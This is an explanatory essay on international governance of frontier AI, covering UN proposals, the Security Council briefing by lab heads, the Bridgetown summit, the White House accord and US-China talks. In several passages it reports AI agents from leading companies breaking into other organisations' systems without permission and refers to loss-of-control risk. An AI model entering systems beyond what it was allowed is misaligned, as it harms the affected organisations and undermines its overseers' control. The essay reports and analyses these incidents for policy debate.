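The table sets Guterres's five requests of September beside his earlier ones on weapons and on help for poorer countries.

| Request | Nearest UN body | What it may do now | What would give it more power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share information on emerging risks | Scientific Panel | Summarise existing research | A resolution creating a voluntary register, or a treaty that makes reporting compulsory |
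| Cooperate on testing | Global Dialogue | Discuss methods | A treaty that obliges states to give testers access |
| Work towards common safeguards | Global Dialogue | Seek "common understandings" in 2027 | A treaty, or matching national laws |
| Responsible pacing | None | The Panel can describe warning signs | A treaty or a Security Council decision |
| Risk management framework with independent oversight | General Assembly | Recommend a framework or open treaty talks | A treaty that sets up an inspectorate |
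| Ban on autonomous weapons | Expert group under the 1980 convention | Draft a text in 2027 and 2028 | A binding protocol, or a separate treaty |
| Money and skills for poorer countries | General Assembly | Set up a fund and ask for contributions | Reliable donors |

No body in the table can test a model against its developer's wishes, inspect a laboratory or punish a violation. Some requests could still make progress without those powers. For instance, the Assembly could set up a register of AI incidents by majority vote. In 1991 it created a similar register, to which governments voluntarily report their imports and exports of major weapons. The Panel noted that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already maintain databases of AI incidents, so the UN would not have to start from nothing. However, the resolution gives the Panel no secure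 channel for incidents too sensitive to publish.

The Panel would need further authority to test AI models. The Assembly could allow the Panel's members to commission their own tests when it reviews the Panel's mandate in the session that opens in September 2027. That would help with models already on the market, which anyone can examine to some extent. To test unreleased models, the testers would need the developer's permission or a national law requiring the developer to give them access. A treaty could oblige every member state to pass such a law.

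The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect a country's nuclear plants because that country has consented in a safeguards agreement, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires of members without nuclear weapons. An AI inspectorate would probably need similar legal instruments, one to create the agency and another to require states to admit its inspectors. The Security Council imposed weapons inspectors on Iraq in 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, but it could not do the same to the United States or China because each has a veto.

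A treaty can also carry its own penalties. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, members may not trade those chemicals with countries that have not joined. Negotiators on AI could try a similar restriction on advanced chips, but only if the countries that make the chips took part.

Of Guterres's requests, pacing has the least basis in the UN's existing powers. The 2027 common understandings could include a list of warning signs based on the Panel's work, but neither the compact nor the 2025 resolution gives any UN body the power to halt a developer whose model shows those signs.

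The Assembly can open treaty talks over the objections of powerful members. In December 2019, a divided Assembly voted to negotiate a convention against cybercrime, despite opposition from the United States and the EU. Governments adopted the text five years later. At that pace, they would adopt an AI treaty around the end of 2031, four years after Guterres's deadline.

### The search for Guterres's successor

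The Security Council had not backed anyone to succeed Guterres by 4 December 2026, four weeks before his term ends. The Council recommends a candidate and the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, under the Charter article cited in the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a recommendation.

Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development agency, led the Council's tenth straw poll on 30 November. Eleven of the fifteen members encouraged her candidacy and four discouraged it, including two permanent members, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Eight members encouraged Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, and five discouraged her, but only one of the five was a permanent member. Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett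 of Guyana had the same totals, with two permanent members against. Rafael Grossi of Argentina, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency, trailed with seven members in favour and eight against, including three permanent members.

Massoud (2026) pointed out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* that the Charter does not provide for a deadlock over the next secretary-general. ABC News reported that some diplomats speculated an under-secretary-general might act as caretaker from 1 January while the Council kept looking and perhaps considered new candidates. A caretaker would have little standing to press Washington and Beijing for a framework that neither had to accept. The co-chairs of the May Dialogue would be preparing their consultations during the same months.

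Two other candidates mentioned AI when they addressed the Assembly in August. Olara Otunnu of Uganda promised to harness its "unprecedented opportunities", and Ivonne A-Baki of Ecuador spoke of safeguarding human dignity in the age of AI (Xinhua's *UN General Assembly holds dialogues with candidates for next secretary-general* (2026)). Neither remark amounts to support for Guterres's framework. Grynspan's agency has treated AI mainly as a development issue. In 2025 it reported that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, were absent from the major discussions on AI governance. She might therefore press for wider participation, though an agency's report is weak evidence of what its head would do about frontier models as Secretary-General.

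## The case for rules that cover every country

The weakness of the UN's AI bodies has not put off the governments and researchers who want common rules for frontier AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. A frontier model can cause harm in countries that had no part in building it.
2. Competition penalises restraint. A company that holds a model back for more tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government that regulates strictly may see its companies fall behind foreign ones.
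3. Most of the people exposed to the risk have no say in how the companies, or the governments that host them, deal with it.
4. So every country where developers work, or to which they could move, should apply the same minimum rules, and the countries that only bear the risk should help to write them.

AI agents from leading companies broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, so the case for international limits now rests partly on incident reports rather than only on extrapolation, as The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) noted. Such an attack can reach any country with an internet connection, and many countries could do little about it. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in November that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams, which handle cyberattacks and other digital emergencies, while low-income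 countries have six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). There are about 25 low-income countries, so most have no team.

The argument depends most on the step about competition. If restraint put no country at a disadvantage, the United States and China could each regulate their own labs, and that would protect Barbados as well as California without any treaty.

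An example with invented numbers shows why supporters doubt that this will happen. Suppose two labs each choose between testing carefully and rushing. If both test carefully, each gains 3. If only one rushes, it gains 4 and the careful lab gains nothing. If both rush, each gains 1, because the risk of disaster cancels most of the profit. Each lab does better by rushing, no matter what its rival does, so both end up with 1 instead of 3. A penalty of 2 for rushing would make careful testing the better choice for both. But if a government penalised only one of the labs, that lab would test carefully and gain nothing, while its rival would rush and gain 4.

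Real labs may face a milder problem. If rushing past a careful rival had a payoff of only 2, perhaps because the lab feared an accident, each would test carefully as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Labs in that position need reliable information about each other more than they need penalties.

Competition explains why rivals need the same rules, but not why the rules should cover countries without a frontier lab, such as Fiji and Paraguay. One reason to include them is that developers could otherwise move there to escape stricter rules, as shipowners have done for decades by registering their vessels abroad. The danger is small while frontier labs depend on huge data centres and scarce chips, but it will grow if training gets much cheaper.

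The other reason is fairness. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva dialogue in July had never taken part in a discussion on AI, according to allAfrica (2026). That is a good argument for inviting them, but attending a meeting doesn't necessarily give a government any influence over AI laboratories.

Rules can cover every country without a world regulator. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, governments agree on minimum standards for civil aviation through a UN agency, and national authorities certify the aircraft and pilots. A country can refuse another's certificates if they fall below the minimum, so an airline from a country with lax certification risks losing its foreign routes. Governments could try something similar with AI models, but AI researchers do not yet have safety tests as good as the ones aviation engineers largely agree on.

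### The Security Council briefing of 23 September

France held the UN Security Council's rotating presidency in September 2026 and used it to convene the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said governments had to regulate AI, as they had the atom, to make the most of it and avoid the worst (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026).

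President Emmanuel Macron had given a less idealistic reason the day before. He told the General Assembly that countries should be able to audit AI models themselves and not "depend on a handful of private actors", Xinhua reported. He added that France intended to compete in the race for frontier models. Common rules could reduce the danger, and would also give countries with smaller AI industries a part in decisions that the United States and China might otherwise make alone.

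Four people briefed the Council: Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. All four accepted that AI had become a security problem, but they asked for different things.

*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* called for licensing like that already used in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. A developer would have to demonstrate to independent experts that a system was safe to train and to deploy. The burden of proof would fall on the developer, who could not begin without a licence, whereas a regulator without licensing powers usually has to find a fault before it can intervene.

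Bengio also wanted developers to report all security incidents, using a common definition, and to carry liability insurance. An insurer that expects a lab to have accidents will charge it more, so the lab has a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong. Insurance would do less about the disasters Bengio fears most, because no insurer could pay for them. Many countries deal with this problem in nuclear power by capping what a plant's operator owes and leaving the state to cover some of the rest.

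A government could adopt Bengio's licensing scheme alone, since national authorities issue the licences in all three of his examples. But a week earlier he had also called for guardrails like those on nuclear arms, backed by institutions and treaties, according to AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He also told the Council that nobody should develop a system that "could cause large-scale harm". Taken literally, this might forbid some models already in use, since a model that is very good at finding software flaws could do great damage in the wrong hands. His licensing test is easier to apply, but the experts would still have to decide how safe a system must be.

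Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for safety standards and asked governments to begin with narrow agreements. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* lists four requests: a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to evaluate and verify what models can do, and international reporting of serious incidents. Unlike a licence, a testing standard does not require a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

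Amodei argued that bioterrorism and loss of control were serious enough for the Security Council and should not be left to economic and technology ministries, according to The Next Web's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026). His proposed ban is a sensible place to start because almost every government already accepts the principle. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop biological weapons, but it has no inspectors and sets no duties for AI developers whose models might help a terrorist.

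Sam Altman of OpenAI mainly asked for cooperation. He said that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and that competing countries had come together before when faced with a powerful new technology (Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)). He also urged developers not to build systems whose alignment and safety they could not adequately assure (Open magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026)). Central News Agency's *Anthropic執行長：為確保AI安全 必要時將放慢腳步* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI's great benefits do not justify taking excessive risks and refusing to slow down. His was the least specific of the four positions, since almost any government could agree to cooperate in this sense without changing a law.

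Clément Delangue of Hugging Face argued for openness, telling the Council that open-source AI had helped his team fight off the July attack on the company, as Stanciuc reported in *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (2026). Anyone can download and run an open model, so its developer can't withdraw it during an emergency. Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026), from a French site with ties to the open-source company Linagora, presents the attack as a case where closed models failed the defenders. The "asymmetry" in its title is the danger Delangue warned of. His experience is useful evidence, but it comes from one attack, and his company's business is sharing open models.

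Licensing AI models is hard to combine with publishing their weights. A regulator can suspend the licence of a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but nobody can recall copies of published weights. This matters for any agreement with China, whose ambassador, Fu Cong, asked countries to promote open-source models. ABC News described this as China's own approach to AI. Fu also supported stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms, so Beijing might accept Amodei's standards more easily than a licence that restricts publication.

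Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that tech leaders were telling governments "in stark terms" that companies could not be left to prevent disaster. He said governments could not ignore them "because they are right", and promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but most UN members do not belong to it. The United States opposed any new global governance structure. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, said the UN was not leading on AI but had not yet been excluded.

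### Brazil, Barbados and the Bridgetown Call

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, Brazil's president, told the General Assembly on 22 September that a handful of technology companies were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel. He said it would be unforgivable not to take up the regulation of big technology companies and AI.

Three company heads addressed the Security Council the next day, so they were not ignoring the UN altogether. Lula's charge is still fair if "bypassing" means companies don't need the UN's agreement for anything important.

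Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made a more practical case when she and the UN hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. She said small states often have no chance to give their views on rules that affect them. She agreed that a frontier lab should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a lab's models in an emergency, and said this had to be a condition of the sale.

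Such a switch could stop a faulty model inside a Barbadian hospital, but it would not stop an agent that was attacking the hospital from abroad. Barbados would also struggle to get the clause into a contract, because it has fewer than 300,000 people and a lab would lose little business by refusing. If a hundred countries insisted on the same clause, a lab that refused would lose much more. Compensation would also be hard for Barbados to secure alone. A Barbadian court could order an American lab to pay, but the bank would probably have to ask an American court to enforce the order unless a treaty settled the matter. Common rules would therefore give small countries bargaining power as well as protection.

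Poorer countries also have a technical reason to take part. The day before the summit, the Scientific Panel reported in a brief that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in a language its developers rarely tested. Any international test would therefore need local versions and people able to run them.

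The Bridgetown summit was smaller than the meeting Guterres had described in September. According to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026), he told reporters then that there was no time to prepare an AI summit for the Assembly's opening weeks, but that a serious one with everybody on board would make sense "at the right moment". The Bridgetown organisers expected about 150 participants, some online, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. They left military AI off the agenda and did not plan to negotiate a text.

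The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes the call, despite its name, as an appeal for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the global South's ability to build and use AI. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run most AI models. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would jointly fund the pools to give every country access to a basic level of computing power.

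A regional pool could let Caribbean researchers test a model in their own languages or adapt an open model for local clinics. It would be far too small to train a frontier model, and it would place no limits on a lab in California. Developing countries want more AI as well as safer AI, and the proposal mostly serves the first aim. According to allAfrica, Brad Smith of Microsoft warned that AI was outpacing safety in some respects, but he also wanted it to spread faster in the global South, which would require computing that his company sells.

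Participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They may have meant the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The leaders of Finland and Norway had issued it, and 32 states and the European Commission had signed it by 20 November. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded this call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

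Three days before the summit, Gill said of Guterres's proposal, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," and described it as a framework that countries could use to build their own AI safety infrastructure. That may be the most that governments would accept within a year. But the argument for common rules requires much more, because a country that did not use the framework could still give its labs an advantage over more careful labs elsewhere.

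### Whether the companies would profit from the rules

Companies sometimes ask for regulation because it hurts their competitors more. A large lab can pay for the testers, lawyers and insurance that a licence requires, while a start-up may not be able to. A slowdown that held every lab at its present level would preserve the leaders' advantage. Warnings that a product is dangerously powerful also advertise how capable it is.

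Bengio acknowledged in his speech that many people suspected a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed that the companies' agents behaved dangerously. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the danger is invented, but a company can profit from a rule even if the danger is real.

Support for rules from people with no frontier lab to protect is more telling. Mottley and Lula would gain nothing from a larger market share for Anthropic or OpenAI. LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build trustworthy AI, has received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, and it could benefit if governments came to favour systems that are "safe by design", as he asked the Council to do. But Bengio doesn't stand to gain from an incumbent lab's lead.

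Some of the proposed rules would also be costly for the companies. In June 2026 Amodei supported mandatory third-party testing and said that governments should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, according to Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. A government with that power could block Anthropic's most valuable product. Rules might still favour the largest labs overall. To limit this, legislators could reserve the heaviest duties for models above a computing threshold, as the EU does, and keep company employees off the bodies that design the tests.

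If the companies agreed on a slowdown among themselves, they would raise a similar but worse suspicion, because competitors that jointly restrict what they sell can look like a cartel. Open magazine reported on an American antitrust lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with the question "AI Safety or Collusion?" in its headline. If governments set the limits instead, voters and courts can at least challenge them.

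### Whether the companies could slow down now

AI companies say they would slow down if they could. "They can," Bengio told the Council, because their own choices created the race. If he is right, competition does not force anyone to rush, and the most important step in his own side's argument for common rules looks much weaker.

The company heads gave him some support. Altman said OpenAI had slowed development unilaterally in the past and would do so again. Amodei promised Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make sure each new release was safe. A sceptic could reasonably ask why the world needs a treaty if companies are already able and willing to slow down.

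Bengio's answer was that "we shouldn't count on it". A lab that can slow down may still have strong reasons not to. In the example of the two labs, either can test carefully, but it does worse if its rival rushes. A lab might accept that loss for a few weeks, but its investors and staff might not accept it for years. Amodei's promise also leaves Anthropic to decide how much slowing is necessary, though Anthropic would lose money by waiting. Even if a lab keeps its word, it can't commit its competitors to slowing down too.

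Supporters of common rules can also welcome a voluntary slowdown, which would be especially useful while a treaty is being negotiated, since that could take years. The rules could later protect careful labs from being undercut by competitors.

These replies make a good case for outside control of the companies, but the American government could impose such control on most frontier labs by itself. The case for covering other countries still depends on whether their developers, especially China's, would use the delay to catch up.

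## The case for leaving AI to national governments and industry

The American government has authority over most frontier labs and does not want other countries to help set the rules for them. Trump's officials believe that the United States can oversee the technology on its own, and that the companies can do most of the work of keeping it safe. Someone could hold the first view without the second, since a voter could want Congress to regulate AI strictly and still see no need for a UN framework.

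### The American position at the UN

Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects" international control of AI, which he called a "globalist scheme", Xinhua reported. He said of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," but also promised to watch it closely. Roytburg reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026) that Trump also said the people who had warned about global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all". The comparison does little to support his case, because the planet has warmed about as much as climate scientists predicted.

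He also wanted to rename AI "super intelligence", according to *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026). He uses the phrase for today's AI as well as for the far more capable systems that researchers call superintelligence.

The next day, in the Security Council, the American delegation opposed any new global structure for governing AI. Before the Assembly opened, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. Roytburg noted that neither the United States nor China supported them.

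American policy on international AI rules changed after Trump returned to office in January 2025. In March 2024, under President Joe Biden, American diplomats had drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote. In February 2025 Trump's vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for surveillance. In September American representatives told the Security Council that they opposed centralised global control of AI, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

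Trump does not reject every international arrangement, however. In the week of his 2026 speech, he and Xi agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents.

### The White House accord of 29 September

A week after the speech, Trump and six executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, met Trump that day, but Amazon did not sign the accord.

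*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of controls the companies promised. The companies did not set deadlines for these controls until 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

| Layer | What each company promised | Deadline |
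|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the audit |
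| Board committee | Receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any faults | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The board committee could be useful because directors who hear directly from auditors would find it harder to claim they were unaware of problems. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack, and that the company ignored them.

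The outside check depends on an auditor whom the company chooses and pays. American companies also hire their own financial auditors, but after the Enron fraud Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect those auditors. The accord's four layers include no equivalent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed to a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who audits the AI auditors. The problem is real, though her firm sells AI audits and may gain from stricter standards for them.

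The accord's safeguards are voluntary, even though a president signed them. The White House did not announce any means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or to hold back a model that fails.

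Companies intended to keep an earlier set of American pledges until regulations on the same issues came into force, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The signatories of the 2026 accord agreed only that it might eventually make sense to turn their promises into law.

The American government still has ways to hurt a company that displeases it. Before the accord, Trump singled out Amodei in an online post and wrote that his administration had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the administration had stalled the release of the company's Mythos model, Roytburg reported. A company in that position might keep its promises without a law requiring it to, but it might also put more effort into pleasing the president than into fixing its models.

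Courts can penalise companies as well. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic warned investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Many American states have passed AI laws, mostly on narrower subjects such as chatbots, though California requires frontier developers to report serious safety incidents. Companies therefore already face some outside rules, although Trump calls the arrangement "self-policing".

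### What the heads of Nvidia and Meta argue

After the White House meeting, Huang said, "There's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety." He said the developers were "moving together as one" and would advance the technology "responsibly and safely". Two weeks earlier, he had called the fears behind Amodei's plan overblown.

Zuckerberg told reporters the accord was "a start". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Read the deal* that he praised its "multiple layers" of auditing and controls and had distanced Meta from calls for a slowdown.

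Both men object to slowing down, but neither mentioned international rules in these remarks. They could consistently oppose a global limit on training while accepting a duty to report accidents. Both also have money at stake, because a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's chip sales and could stop Meta from catching up with the leading labs.

Zuckerberg's earlier argument that market forces will make models safe is partly right. A bank will stop paying for an AI agent that loses its customers' money. But Hugging Face was not the customer in the tests that went wrong, so it could not punish OpenAI by cancelling a subscription. Economists call a cost to outsiders like this an externality, and the usual remedies are liability and regulation. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants both. Duball reported that he argued frontier developers are making unsafe decisions whose costs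 fall on the American people.

Pascal has a good reply to the claim that industry can police itself, but American courts and legislators could act on it without a treaty. A victim abroad would find it harder to get compensation.

### Who should decide

An American diplomat told the General Assembly in February that its AI bodies went beyond the UN's mandate, and Trump's attack on a "globalist scheme" rests on a similar idea. American voters can remove a president who handles AI badly, but not a UN official. Vance also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

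This is a fair objection to a world regulator that could overrule Congress, but it is much weaker against a treaty, which the United States would join only if its president chose to and two-thirds of the Senate agreed. The United States could also veto any framework that the Security Council tried to impose.

Other countries also have elected governments, but voters in Barbados, for example, have no say in how a Californian lab tests an AI agent that could attack their hospitals. If people should control the risks they face through their own governments, those governments need some agreement with the government of the country where the lab is based.

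The accord is also a weak example of democratic control. Congress did not vote on it, and most Americans Quinnipiac polled that month wanted mandatory standards.

### Rivals and the lead over China

Many American politicians fear that China would sign an agreement to slow AI development and then carry on in secret. Vance made a similar argument in 2025, when he told an interviewer that Americans could end up at the mercy of Chinese AI if the United States paused and China did not.

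This argument counts against any international limit on AI development that members cannot verify, whether the UN writes it or two governments do. It would also count against an American law that slowed only American labs. But some safeguards are worth having even if a rival cheats. For example, Americans are safer if American labs have to secure the computers on which they test dangerous models.

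On 29 September, Trump said there would be no "second place" in the race, and explained his reluctance to cooperate with China by saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." A country that is ahead gives up more by stopping, but it can also demand better terms than it could after losing its lead. Leading also does not protect Americans from their own labs' accidents. Mascellino noted that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission.

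### Growth and lives lost to delay

Trump expects AI to be "bigger than the industrial revolution" and says he will not stifle it. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths a form of murder.

Suppose that AI will eventually save a million lives a year through better medicine, and that safety rules delay this by six months. The delay would then lead to 500,000 deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, it would prevent as many deaths, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by one in 16,000. Somebody who takes extinction seriously may find the delay worthwhile, but Trump, who has called the threat a "hoax", would see no benefit to weigh against the deaths.

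The calculation depends on the delay making AI safer. It might, if labs used the six months to fix their safeguards. If they only waited, or a less careful rival overtook them, the delay could hold back AI's benefits without making it safer. The calculation also depends on which AI the rules cover. The eye screening in India, for example, needed only a fairly specialised system, so a rule aimed at frontier models might not have delayed it.

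When a rule does cause delay, the effect on a patient is the same whether Congress or the UN wrote it. The argument about delay therefore applies equally to strict national and international laws, and hardly at all to an incident register. It is also hard to reconcile with Huang's claim that safety and innovation do not conflict. If he is right, a well-designed safety rule should reduce growth only slightly.

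### Large firms and censorship

American representatives warned the Security Council in 2025 that overregulation could concentrate power further. Vance had said in Paris that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Licences could favour large labs, though exempting smaller models would reduce that advantage.

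Self-regulation has the same problem. Under the accord, six of the richest companies in the industry will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Smaller developers are not included, though customers or legislators might later expect them to follow the same standards. Concern about large firms is a reason to watch who writes both national and international rules.

A more specific worry is that international rules could promote censorship. Governments that jail their critics would have votes in a UN negotiation, and they might try to classify a model as "harmful" for answering questions about a massacre or an opposition leader. The AI Action Plan's complaint about surveillance standards reflects this worry. In 2023, under Biden, the United States had already warned the Security Council against using AI to censor or repress people, according to Slodkowski.

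Negotiators could largely avoid the risk of censorship by leaving political speech out of the agreement. Rules on biological weapons, hacking and loss of control over AI do not require anyone to decide which opinions a chatbot may express. Guterres's wider agenda, which includes human rights and the protection of children, gives censors more opportunities, so the objection is stronger against a broad framework than a narrow one.

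### Slow institutions

US House Speaker Mike Johnson said after the White House meeting that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals a House task force on AI had published less than two years earlier, in December 2024. If Congress cannot keep up, 193 governments negotiating by consensus will probably do worse. The talks on autonomous weapons, for example, have already gone on for more than ten years.

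The companies moved faster, signing the accord 17 days after Amodei published his plan for slowing development. But they agreed so quickly partly because they promised so little, and they needed another two months to set the first deadlines.

A treaty can let its members update technical details later. Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote to speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers, and the decision binds them without a new ratification. An AI treaty could let members update their tests in the same way, but they would first have to agree on the treaty, which might take years. The slowness of treaty-making is therefore a stronger reason to have national rules in the meantime than to give up on international ones.

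### The UN as the place to make the rules

Trump ended his September speech by attacking the UN, calling members of its Human Rights Council "craven hypocrites" who had little to say about the persecution of Christians (Griffing, 2026, *‘Craven Hypocrites!’ Trump Rages at UN Officials in Wild UN Speech*). Repressive governments have often sat on that council, and it is reasonable to doubt that they would protect free expression in rules on AI.

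Iran and North Korea both belong to the UN's civil aviation agency, and American airlines still rely on its standards. Technical bodies with a narrow task can work even with members like these. If a UN body for AI could not, governments could write the rules elsewhere.

Secrecy is a harder problem for the UN. Jay Clayton, who leads the White House task force, is also the director of national intelligence, so he can receive findings that a lab would not want to publish. At the December meeting, his officials and the companies discussed weaknesses AI had recently found in cryptography. They repeated the government's assessment that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A lab could hardly share such details with every UN member. The International Atomic Energy Agency protects confidential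 information about nuclear plants, but an AI agency would have to earn the same trust, and its secrets might be easier to copy and use.

Guterres admitted some of the UN's weaknesses in his address. Slodkowski quoted him as saying that "our mechanisms for collective action are under growing strain" and that global institutions still reflect the interests "of a largely bygone age". The Security Council, whose five permanent members were chosen in 1945, is an obvious example. Guterres wants to reform these institutions to give newer powers more influence. Trump sees the UN's failings as a reason to stay away, and a reform that weakened the American veto would give him another.

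The UN is weak partly because the United States has withdrawn from several of its agencies and slashed its funding, while Trump and others criticise it as bloated and ineffective. An overseer of frontier AI would need computing power for its tests and engineers whom the labs also want to hire, and a UN short of money would struggle to pay for either. Other governments could make up the difference, or the overseer could charge the labs for testing, as medicines regulators charge drug companies. Even with enough money, its testers could not enter an American lab unless the American government let them in.

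## The case for starting with a few states or companies

Trump's officials reject global control of AI but have been arranging talks with China about AI incidents. These positions are compatible if the few governments that host frontier labs can manage the danger among themselves. Some people want to start with a small group because they expect it to agree sooner and promise more, a reason that doesn't require sharing Trump's view of the UN.

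The United States and China have most of the known AI computing capacity, and a handful of companies train the most capable systems. An agreement among them would cover most of the risk, and the other 191 UN members could not block or weaken it.

Suppose, for illustration, that each government independently has a 98 percent chance of accepting a draft. The chance that two governments both accept it is 96 percent, but the chance that all 193 UN members do is only 2 percent. The UN can avoid the need for unanimity by voting, though a majority vote on AI would not bind the governments that voted against it. The calculation also assumes that every government is equally willing. If the United States had only a 20 percent chance of accepting inspections, a two-country inspection deal that included it would fail at least 80 percent of the time.

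Arms control offers some evidence that small groups can move faster. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space after ten days of talks in Moscow, although wider negotiations had been stalled for years. More than 100 countries later joined. France and China did not, and both tested weapons in the atmosphere for another decade or more.

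Small groups have also accepted stricter checks. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors outside each other's missile factories, in Utah and in the Russian town of Votkinsk. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which almost every country has joined, does not require the nuclear-armed states to admit inspectors to their missile factories. But a two-country treaty can collapse when one country leaves, as the missile treaty did in 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating.

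### The US-China incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). American and Chinese officials had met on the subject once before, in Geneva in 2024, under Biden. Self-interest was part of the case for resuming. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials expected the talks to give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China could learn similar things about the United States.

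Treasury Secretary Bessent raised the notification mechanism for AI incidents when he met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Bessent said that moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*). The Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

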